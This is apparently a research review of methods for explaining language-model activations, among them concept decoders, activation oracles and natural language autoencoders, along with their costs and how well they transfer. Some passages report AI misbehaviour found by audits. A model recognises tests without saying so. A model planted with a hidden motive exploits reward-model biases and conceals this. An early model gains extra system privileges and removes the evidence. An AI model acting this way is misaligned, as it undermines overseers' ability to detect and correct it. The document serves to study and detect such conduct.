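Another way to rein in a clever explainer is to limit what it receives. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, put a narrow channel between the target, Llama-3.1-8B, and the model that answers the questions. For each token, an encoder takes an activation a, with 4,096 numbers, and scores it against 32,768 learned concepts. It keeps the 16 highest scores, sets the rest to zero and converts the result back into a vector:

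a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b).

Here W_enc and b produce the scores, TopK keeps the highest ones, and W_emb makes the new vector a′. A decoder, which is a copy of Llama with an adapter, receives a′ and the question but not the original activation. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, it cannot select concepts to suit a particular answer. An auditor can look up which concepts were active, though at 16 per token the list soon gets long.

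Training starts with web text cut into passages of 48 tokens. Llama reads the first 32, the encoder compresses Llama's activations for tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder learns to predict the last 16. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder on questions about what Llama assumes about its user. This stage uses only conversations in which Llama's own answers to several questions were consistent with the assumption. The labels therefore depend partly on how Llama behaves, whereas LatentQA's labels come from text that someone wrote for it.

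This training left out two user attributes, gender and age, but the decoder eventually did about as well on them as a LatentQA model that received full activations. The active concepts are not always ones a person would choose. For example, when Llama had been told that a user had "male-pattern genetic predispositions", the relevant concepts for the user's next message, which was about hormones, included the names Jeff and Luis.

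Huang and colleagues also tested whether the decoder could reveal information that Llama would not report. They asked Llama for large prime numbers, such as the 9,973rd, and included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to describe a made-up mathematical trick. The decoder often reported the secret shortcut, but the version without the concept list did best, with LatentQA a close second. Since the hint was in the user's message, an explainer could also have succeeded by recovering that text.

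A second test gives better evidence that the decoder used the activations, because the text contained no hint of the answer. The researchers gave Llama the message "Hi." and added a vector for a concept, such as oceans, to its activations. The decoder named the concept far more often than either LatentQA or Llama itself, and after enough training it did as well with 16 concepts as with full activations.

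The concept list can also help check a surprising answer. Llama refuses to explain how to build a bomb and usually says it is concerned about safety. When asked whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 such refusals, one of the most active concepts had a description mentioning legal contexts. But the same description also covered full stops and "references to future events", so the concept may have little to do with the law.

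The decoder's explanation of an arithmetic mistake has stronger support. Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9, and the decoder's explanations referred to times and dates in about 30% of such comparisons. Date concepts were active more than 90% of the time. Earlier work found that suppressing date-related neurons corrected the error, which shows that these concepts affect the answer as well as being present in the activations.

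With this approach, concepts stopped becoming much easier to interpret at around 100 million training tokens. By then, ordinary sparse autoencoders, which learn features by reconstructing activations, had overtaken it when allowed 50 active features per token.

### Newer oracles

Oracles proved frustrating to use outside their original tests. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) asked the released oracles about a model's reasoning on mathematics, physics and logic problems. Of 77 answers, 49.4% were vague or generic. An answer such as "the model is uncertain about its calculation" is hard to disprove but not very useful.

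Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, blame part of this on the LatentQA questions. Many are about details of a prompt that the activations may not contain, which encourages guessing. To make better questions, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of thought from the target model. Sonnet split it in two and wrote a question about the second part, to be answered from activations in the first. The question was supposed to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Sonnet couldn't see the activations, so it had to guess whether they were enough to answer the question.

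Before any changes, the oracle scored 0.244 on AObench, the researchers' own set of tests, where zero is chance. Replacing only the LatentQA questions raised the score to 0.310, while replacing only the web text in the nearby-token task with text the target had written raised it to 0.274. Combining both changes with activations from five neighbouring layers and a stronger injection raised it to 0.435. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, so vague answers were still common.

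Bauer and colleagues describe the improvements in capability as marginal but those in ease of use as substantial. When they trained oracles on particular tasks, the oracles matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. This weakens the case for "probes on demand", because an oracle that needs task-specific training to match a probe loses its main advantage.

Some poor results may come from how people read the oracle's answers. The Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, no better than chance. But in 83% of pairs, it gave "Yes" a higher probability for the sycophantic case than for the honest one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also compares probabilities, using an oracle to find out whether a model believes it is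 in a test or in real use. The researchers ask the question with the two options in both orders and average the results, so that a preference for the last option cancels out.

More recent training methods give the oracle more of the target's activations. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), the oracle for Qwen3.6-27B receives activations from every layer, each inserted at the matching layer of the oracle. A quarter of its training consists of predicting the target's own replies or the next step in its chain of thought. The rest is split equally between answering questions about the user and predicting nearby web text. Part of the training now depends on what the target model does, as with Huang and colleagues' labels.

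However, specialising an oracle can backfire. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to name the concept involved in their fine-tuning. According to the researchers' forum post, an ordinary oracle can still recover the concept from the same activations, and a linear probe can find it inside the fine-tuned oracle. Disabling some of the fine-tuned oracle's middle and later layers restores its ability to name the concept. The information therefore reaches the oracle but is missing from its answers, which usually sound confident anyway.

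## Can an explainer be trained without labelled explanations?

An explainer can, for the most part, be trained without labelled explanations. One model can describe an activation while a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training can reward both for a close match. Descriptions from such a pair helped Anthropic trace a fault in one of its models to bad training data. However, the reward does not require the descriptions to be true, and researchers have trained a pair that scores almost as well even though nearly all its claims are wrong.

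Activation oracles need labelled answers, which are available only for a narrow range of questions. Nobody can write the correct description of an activation taken while a model reads the middle of an ordinary web page, because nobody knows everything the activation's thousands of numbers represent.

### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use the activation itself as the correct answer. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two halves, both of which start as copies of the target model:

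- The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes an explanation z, usually a few short paragraphs. The researchers insert h into a fixed prompt, in a place where the model would normally process a word.
- The reconstructor receives only z and outputs a vector ĥ. It contains the target's layers up to the one that h came from, plus a small learned step that converts its last activation into ĥ.

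The researchers scale every activation to length 1 and train the two halves to reduce the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² over a large collection of text. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the mean is (0.5, 0.5). The squared distance from each activation to the mean is 0.5. If the reconstructor outputs (0.8, 0.2) for the first and (0.4, 0.6) for the second, the squared errors are 0.08 and 0.32, which average 0.2. The FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6.

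### How the two halves learn

Unmodified copies of the target make a poor starting point, because the verbalizer cannot interpret a middle-layer activation inserted in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. For a passage that breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos", one feature in Claude's summary is the need to complete the name "Joseon Dynasty". The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

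Claude reads the text but not the activation, so its summaries are guesses, much like the labels for activation oracles. The method therefore isn't entirely free of labels. The summaries also continue to influence the style of the explanations. *Some observations about NLA explanations* suggests that the last paragraph of an explanation always covers the final token because of the warm-start prompt.

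In the main stage, each training step works as follows:

1. The verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation in a batch.
2. The reconstructor turns each explanation into a vector ĥ, and the explanation earns a reward based on −‖h − ĥ‖².
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the explanations that scored above average for that activation, and less likely to write the others.
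4. The reconstructor takes one step of ordinary regression, which moves its outputs closer to the original activations.

The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because the reconstruction error cannot be backpropagated through its discrete word choices. FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of steps adds about the same amount. The NLAs in the paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

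### Why the text need not be readable or true

Because the loss compares only h and ĥ, the verbalizer and reconstructor could in principle develop a code that no person can read, or the verbalizer could copy out the input text for the reconstructor to process again. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers produced garbled text while FVE rose.

The warm start prevents this at the beginning, and a penalty for drifting too far from the initial model helps afterwards. Explanations are shorter than 500 tokens, while many training contexts are longer, so the verbalizer can't copy everything. To look for a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. FVE dropped only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. Writing quality still declined steadily during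 training.

FVE does not measure whether an explanation is true. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) trained two NLAs on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. One had the usual warm start. The other was warm-started on false statements, loosely related to each text, that Claude had been told to write. After reinforcement learning, the FVE was 0.70 for the normal NLA and 0.68 for the other. A language model then checked the claims in their explanations against the texts, and rated 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims as accurate, compared with 0.7% of the other's.

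A few accurate words may be enough for reconstruction. Claude almost always quoted the final word of the text correctly, even when it invented everything else. Zhang and Turner trained another NLA on only the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the final token, and it reached an FVE of 0.67.

They also added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, then dropped it completely within the first 100 of 780 steps of reinforcement learning. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it used up space without helping the reconstructor. Training therefore removes words that carry no information about the activation, but it can keep false statements that carry some.

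Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly describing what the activation does. A library's shelf mark similarly picks out one book without describing its contents.

### Does better reconstruction mean better explanations?

Early in training, explanations become more informative as reconstruction improves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tests with known answers. Scores rose with FVE, though sometimes only a little: on one classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. This NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but the best scores on four of the five tests, so FVE is a poor guide for comparing NLAs for different models.

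Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, followed NLAs for Qwen3-8B through 500 training steps. Every test score improved greatly in the first 100. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words and concepts that the researchers had injected, but got worse at naming the method behind a maths answer and the period in which a book was written, while reconstruction continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help rebuild the activation may crowd out details that would help an auditor.

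They also found that a reconstructor can reach a fairly high FVE without an explanation. One that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text reached 0.64.

Another of their tests gives better evidence that NLAs can be useful. Qwen3-8B had to guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate with NLA explanations of its own activations than with the text itself. The activations apparently contain information that the model does not use well when asked for it directly. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so an NLA has less room to improve accuracy on this test when the target is a stronger model.

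### Checking explanations against other evidence

The loss does not guarantee that the explanations are true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for independent evidence for what the explanations suggested. Most of their case studies are about Claude Opus 4.6.

In the first, Opus had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". It normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's explanation of the line break, before any of the second line existed, already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the explanation so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference, Δ = ĥ_edited − ĥ_original, to the model's activation at the line break:

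h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖.

The number α sets the strength of the edit. When α was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn words into vectors that change the model's output in the expected way. It is weaker evidence that the verbalizer had detected a real plan, because strongly steering the model towards "mouse" might change its rhyme even if it had not planned one.

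A second edit did not name the desired output. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for a random odd number. Opus almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and added the resulting vector, Opus gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than with a random vector. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

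#### Answers in the wrong language

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language to a message written entirely in English. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka, but NLA explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different reply language, the explanations mentioned that language long before the reply and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

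The model seemed to keep returning to the idea that the user was really a speaker of that language. The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language, and they later found such examples. This is probably the most convincing case study, because the faulty data exist independently of the NLA, so the researchers could check the explanations against them.

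Another check compared the explanations with an attribution graph, a different interpretability method that estimates how much each internal feature affects an output. The researchers gave Opus a sum with the answer 491 and a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and used that answer instead of the tool's. The graph supported this, showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool ran and influenced the reply more than the tool's result did.

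#### Signs that the model recognises a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves better than it otherwise would. A model sometimes writes that it suspects a test, but it could also represent the suspicion without writing it down. To look for unwritten suspicion, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had a language model check the NLA explanations of those tokens for references to a test. They flagged the conversation if any of the 50 explanations contained one.

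According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), this method flagged 16% of conversations in a test of destructive actions during coding, although Opus never wrote that it suspected anything. It also flagged 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

Nobody can observe what the model "believed", so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed in the expected direction. Adding a vector for "this is a test" to the model's activations raised the share of flagged conversations on all six evaluations they tried. Subtracting the vector lowered the share. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests, and the share fell or stayed the same on every one, though several differences were too small to be conclusive.

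The vector experiment shows only that the explanations respond to a signal the researchers had added to the activations. The percentages are more meaningful when compared between tests than individually, and they are not estimates of how often the model thinks it is in a test. They depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens, and in a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA flagged fewer conversations than the model's own written remarks did.

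### An audit with a known answer

The researchers also ran an auditing game on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Its training included fake documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to hide this.

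An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. To win, the agent had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited known biases in reward models, so noticing the chocolate was not enough. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

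This is a clear improvement on a hard task, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The NLA gave no benefit when the agent could search only the pretraining data, because a search for "reward model" found the fake study almost immediately. The NLA mainly helped agents connect an odd habit to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. The choice of layer also mattered, as explanations from NLAs for a later layer included individual biases but not reward models.

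The source of the winning information is also uncertain. The NLA trained only on generic text, but both halves started as copies of the misaligned model, so their weights already contained knowledge of the fake study. A verbalizer that names the study might be decoding it from the activation, or producing it from its weights in response to a vaguer signal. An auditor looking for the motive can use the information either way, but it accurately describes the activation only if the verbalizer decoded it from there.

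Anthropic has kept using NLAs in audits. Bazzani and Mossing report that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs revealed cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model's reply mentioned one. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised a way to gain extra system privileges and then removed the evidence. The NLA explanations described this as an attempt to avoid detection.

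### A second version of the same idea

In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, Chalnev independently built a very similar system for Qwen3-8B and was less impressed with the results. Chalnev warm-started the system on about 50,000 examples of the kinds that activation oracles learn from, instead of summaries, then ran 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning with four descriptions per activation. The reward was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Reconstructions reached about 0.8.

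The descriptions were specific enough to identify activations. Among 1,000 candidates, the rebuilt vector was closest to the correct activation 95.7% of the time. But the details were often wrong. For a word problem where Alice gives apples to Bob, the description had Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev says the retrieval result mostly confirms that the cycle works, not that the descriptions are good.

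Chalnev then compared the descriptions with linear probes on yes/no questions about a text. A language model answered from the description, while the probe used the activation directly. The table shows accuracy for the activation at the final token. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Question | Linear probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Is it about sport? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
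| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Language identification | 99.5% | 50.7% |
| Language identification, after multilingual training | 99.5% | 78.5% |

On multiplication problems with two-digit answers, the description never contained the exact answer but contained the correct first digit 52% of the time. A probe identified the first digit every time, so the activation held information missing from the description.

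Chalnev blames the training signal. Guessing the original text is an easy way to put the reconstructor into the right state, especially when the reconstructor is a fine-tuned version of the target. Chalnev also expected the starting point to matter, because training would reinforce whichever the explainer did first, describing or guessing. Zhang and Turner's experiment supports this. The starting point may also partly explain why Anthropic's NLAs, which start from summaries, produce more useful text. But those NLAs also explain much larger models, and no experiment has separated the two causes.

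### Examples instead of descriptions

An explainer can also take an activation and write text that produces a similar one, instead of describing it. Researchers have long interpreted directions in a model's activations by searching large collections of text for passages that activate them strongly. A direction is a vector whose length doesn't matter. It could come from an activation, a learned feature or a steering vector, which people add to activations to change a model's behaviour.

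De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a model to write such passages. They call it a maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM). It receives a direction v and writes a text x, which the researchers then run through the unmodified target model, Qwen3.6-27B. The score is

s(v, x) = the highest value of cos(v, h_t(x)) over the tokens t in x,

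where h_t(x) is the target's activation at token t. The MAEM starts as a copy of the target and first learns from 8 million automatically collected pairs of directions and texts. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for a higher score. The reward comes directly from the target model, so there is no reconstructor with which the MAEM could develop a private code.

The table compares the MAEM with an NLA for the same target and with a search through 10 million tokens of text.

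| Test | MAEM | NLA | Text search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to an activation from new text | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Identifying the concept behind a steering vector | 95.8% | 92.8% | 61.4% |
| Naming an unstated concept in a short passage | 28.4% | 48.0% | 8.8% |
| Naming an unstated step in a factual question | 50.0% | 81.5% | 31.5% |

The MAEM has an advantage in the first row because it trained on a very similar measure, while an NLA's descriptions aren't meant to imitate the input. On steering vectors, the difference between the two is within the margin of error. The NLA was better at naming things the target had to work out, but it used about four times as many tokens.

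The main advantage of an example is that anyone can check it by running the target model and measuring the similarity, without trusting a judge or a reconstructor. An example also makes no claim about the input, so it cannot be false in the way a description can. It can also illustrate a pattern that has no convenient word.

But the check confirms only that the example activates the direction, not why. In one test, the target was given an unfinished sentence about a large mammal that rhymes with "chair" and appears on a state flag. The MAEM generated a sentence about a brown bear on a state flag. The example is useful because the word "bear" was not in the original. However, the two sentences also share a topic and an ending, and a high similarity score doesn't show which of these shared features the activation represents.

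Someone therefore has to work out what the examples have in common, which is harder when they are too alike. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a language model describe features from MAEM examples, the descriptions matched only 38% of the new passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on passages from a text search. By one measure of variety, eight MAEM examples of a feature amounted to 2.2 distinct texts, compared with 2.9 for the search. The training rewards the single best match and has no term for variety.

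In 64 attempts, the MAEM also could not activate 6.5% of the features in the test. It failed far more often on features related to lists and tables than on features related to topics. When the researchers trained small adapters to make the target write certain words after a trigger, the MAEM often named triggers like "Norway" but never a three-digit code.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that such features will be hard for any explainer that receives a single direction, because the direction alone may not determine the context in which the feature is active. If they are right, NLAs and activation oracles should both fail more often on these features than on others, but they have not tested this.

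## How much work does a general explainer save, and does it carry over to new models and modalities?

A general explainer saves a lot of work if people want thousands of explanations of one model or its close relatives. Using it on an unrelated language model requires retraining at least part of it, and the retrained explainer may work poorly on anything unlike its training data. The best-tested activation explainers work only on language models processing text.

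### Less tuning for each task

A general explainer saves work partly by reducing the number of models needed. Uni-NLX replaced seven separately trained models with one, and a single activation oracle can answer questions that would otherwise each need their own linear probe.

A general explainer can also save tuning work. Activation Difference Lens, the specialised method that Karvonen and colleagues compared with their oracle, adds vectors to a model's activations to exaggerate the effects of fine-tuning. It works best when the vectors are strong enough to push the model close to incoherence, and its developers used about 100 trial runs to find the right strength. The oracle needed only the vectors and one fixed question, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?"

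The wording of the questions still needs some tuning. For each secret-keeping game, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions and kept the one that worked better on a separate set of prompts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question could change the scores by about 10%. An auditor who doesn't know the secret has no correct answers to help choose the best wording.

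### What training and use cost

Compute is usually measured in GPU-hours, each equal to one graphics processor running for one hour. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for Qwen3-8B in 10 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, and one for Llama-3.3-70B in 90 GPU-hours on the newer H200.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) take far more compute to train. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B on two machines with eight H100s each for 1.5 days, or 576 GPU-hours. This raised the fraction of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. The GPU-hour total excludes the warm start and the summaries that Claude wrote for it.

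Training an NLA takes a lot of compute because the verbalizer has to write many explanations. Bazzani and Mossing trained their Qwen3-8B NLA for 500 steps, with a batch size of 256 and eight explanations per activation. If the batch size counts activations, the verbalizer wrote about a million explanations.

Running an NLA also takes considerable compute. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token conversation produces about five million tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain longer conversations in full. They also rule out running an NLA on every token while a model is in training, although linear probes or sparse autoencoders might need little enough compute for that.

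Anthropic has released NLAs for several popular open models, so people who want to explain one of those models don't need to train their own. Lin and Chanin (2026) describe a free service for two of these NLAs on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. By default, each user can request explanations for up to 1,920 tokens an hour, so explaining every token in a 10,000-token conversation would take more than five hours.

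### When does training pay for itself?

Suppose training an explainer costs F and each explanation then costs c. A method that needs no training costs b per explanation, where b is larger than c. For N explanations, the two totals are F + cN and bN, which are equal when

N* = F / (b − c).

Training is cheaper overall for anyone who needs more than N* explanations.

The usual method that requires no training is to have a large commercial model describe a feature from example texts, as GPT-4o did for the X-ray model MAIRA-2. Lin and Chanin say this can be expensive and an NLA is cheaper, but they don't give prices. The calculation below therefore uses invented prices: $3 per GPU-hour, 5 cents per explanation from a commercial model and 0.1 cents per explanation from a trained explainer. For the Qwen3-8B oracle, F is $30, so N* = 30 / (0.05 − 0.001), or about 610.

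| Explainer | GPU-hours | Training cost | Explanations to break even | Break-even if only its output needs a 3-cent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle for Qwen3-8B | 10 | $30 | 610 | 1,600 |
| Oracle for Llama-3.3-70B | 90 | $270 | 5,500 | 14,000 |
| NLA for Gemma-3-27B | 576 | $1,728 | 35,000 | 91,000 |

If every token is explained, even the NLA saves as much work as its training took after four 10,000-token conversations. For an auditor with a few questions about one model, the work saved would not by itself justify training any of the three.

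The last column adds the cost of checking. If each of the trained explainer's outputs costs k to check, and the alternative's outputs need no check, the formula becomes

N* = F / (b − c − k).

At these prices, the trained explainer never breaks even if a check costs 4.9 cents or more, because checking uses up the whole saving. If both methods need the same check, its cost k cancels out and the original break-even point still applies. That may be the fairer comparison, since GPT-4o's descriptions were mostly poor too.

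Having people check the explanations would cost far more than any of these figures. If a researcher's time costs $50 an hour, spending an hour checking one surprising claim against the training data costs as much as generating 50,000 explanations. An explainer that produces plausible but false leads can therefore be expensive to use, even if each explanation is cheap.

The break-even point also applies to each target model separately. Ten unrelated targets need ten explainers, and each explainer must produce 35,000 explanations to break even. But if one NLA works unchanged on ten fine-tuned copies of the same model, the average number needed per copy falls to 3,500. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their NLAs seem to transfer well between versions of a model, but they did not study this carefully.

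### Learning from expensive labels

The case for training a general explainer is strongest when there are many things to explain. A sparse autoencoder can have hundreds of thousands of features, and the usual way of labelling them requires running the target model on a large body of text to find examples for each one. Every new autoencoder requires repeating this process.

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 models to label a feature from its direction, without example texts. One of their autoencoders has about 262,000 features. At the invented prices above, labelling them all would cost $13,100 with a commercial model and $262 with a trained explainer.

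The training labels came from a method that the researchers say takes a lot of compute, and they kept only the labels that passed a quality filter. They tested the 27-billion-parameter explainer on 1,000 new features that had especially reliable labels. Most of the improvement came from the first 1,500 training examples, which raised the share of its labels that agreed with the existing ones from 1.2% to 41.3%. After 48,000 examples, 56.1% agreed.

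The trained explainer also worked on a different autoencoder for the same layer without extra training, and its labels agreed with those from the more compute-intensive method 65.9% of the time. Researchers therefore don't have to repeat the whole process each time they train a new autoencoder on that layer. But agreement between the two methods doesn't show that the labels are right, and the methods disagreed on nearly half of the labels for the original autoencoder.

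### Sharing an explainer between language models

An oracle normally starts as a copy of its target, so each new target needs a new oracle. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (UAV, 2026) instead shares one language model, the decoder, between several targets. An adapter converts an activation from the target into 64 vectors. The decoder processes these like words at the start of its prompt, then answers a question about them.

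Training has two stages:

1. The adapter learns to make the frozen decoder reproduce the text that led to the activation. This stage uses about 470,000 short texts.
2. The adapter and a low-rank adapter inside the decoder learn to answer questions about the text, using about 950,000 questions and answers.

The researchers run the target model once and save its activations, so they don't need to keep the target in memory while training the decoder. This lets a small decoder explain a large target. With the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 as both target and decoder, one pass through the data for both stages took 33.6 GPU-hours. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the decoder instead, it took 14.3 GPU-hours, and the prediction error on held-out data rose only from 1.60 to 1.66.

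These figures cover one pass of each stage, but training can run for up to 16 passes in the first stage and 10 in the second. A single pass of each already takes longer than Karvonen and colleagues' whole training run for Qwen3-8B, though probably on slower processors. Within UAV, sharing a small decoder clearly takes less compute than using a large target model to explain itself, but it is unclear whether it takes less than training an ordinary oracle.

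The researchers shared the decoder across targets in two ways. In most experiments, they trained a new activation adapter and a new low-rank adapter for each target, so the targets shared only the decoder's original weights. In the stricter version, they froze everything in a decoder trained on one target and trained only a new activation adapter for the next. They tried this from Llama to Qwen and from Qwen to Llama.

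The table gives BERTScores for the answers, compared with reference answers. Higher is better.

| Target | Explainer | Factual questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, fully trained | 0.421 | 0.379 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B, fully trained | 0.402 | 0.369 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B, new activation adapter only | 0.381 | 0.346 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Activation oracle | 0.397 | 0.362 |
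| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, fully trained | 0.374 | 0.344 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, new activation adapter only | 0.372 | 0.347 |

By this measure, a reused decoder did as well as a fully trained one when the target model was Qwen, and somewhat worse when it was Llama.

However, BERTScore can give a wrong answer partial credit for sharing words and a topic with the correct one. For example, one source text was about Syria moving its security forces out of parts of Lebanon, and UAV answered that Lebanese forces were entering a refugee camp. Two language models compared samples of UAV's answers with the source texts. They judged 64% to 70% of the answers to factual questions to be at least roughly on topic, but only 24% to 30% to have roughly accurate details. For summaries of a whole text, only 4% to 6% had roughly accurate details. If most answers have wrong details whichever decoder writes them,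 a small difference in BERTScore is weak evidence that nothing is lost.

#### Which part carries over?

Less of the explainer carries over than the word "universal" suggests. The researchers reuse a low-rank adapter with 132 million trainable parameters, but they must train an activation adapter with about 241 million for each new target and layer.

Another experiment tested the fine-tuned decoder, which is the reused part, without giving it an activation. It still did fairly well on classification questions but much worse on facts and summaries. It had learned how to answer the kinds of question in the training data, but the knowledge of how to interpret a particular model's activations is mostly in the activation adapter, which has to be retrained.

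Training an explainer on a new task can also make it worse at old ones. After further training on factual questions, a version of UAV that had learned classification and summaries raised its BERTScore on facts from 0.143 to 0.366, but its score on the original tasks fell from 0.314 to 0.195. Training on all the tasks together avoided nearly all of this loss, but it required training on the old data again.

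### Do models explain themselves better?

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* reports a larger disadvantage for outside explainers. Li and colleagues tested whether models have privileged access to their own computations in three tasks: describing what activates an internal feature, predicting the effect of replacing an activation, and predicting the effect of removing part of the input. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was more capable.

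The table shows results for describing the internals of Llama-3.1-8B. All the trained explainers learned from labelled features. For new features, a language model scored how closely each description matched the existing label. The other columns test whole activations and the differences between pairs of activations, two kinds of vector that were not in the training data. Those scores measure how well a description predicts which tokens will activate the vector. All scores are out of 100.

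| Explainer | New features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with alignment first | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Copying the label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

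"Privileged access" may be a misleading name for this result. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model in the same family, explained Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B explained itself. The explainer seems to need to encode information in a similar way to the target, and using a copy of the target is the easiest way to ensure that. Li and colleagues also found that explainers did better the more similar they were to their targets.

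The results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama support this interpretation. Its activations have a different number of dimensions from the target's, so it needs a matrix to convert between the two. When the researchers started with a random matrix and trained it along with the explainer, the 70-billion-parameter model did worse than Qwen3-8B. When they first trained the matrix to match the two models' activations on the same text, its score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8. Poor conversion therefore caused a large part of the disadvantage, but not all of it, since the smaller target still scored higher, at 49.7.

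The two papers conflict less than they first appear to. UAV's activation adapter is much more elaborate than a single matrix, and its first training stage does the same job as the matching step that helped the larger Llama. UAV's test questions also came from the same 15 sources as its training questions. In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B was only six points behind the target on familiar kinds of vector, but less than half as good on unfamiliar ones, where copying the nearest training label worked better.

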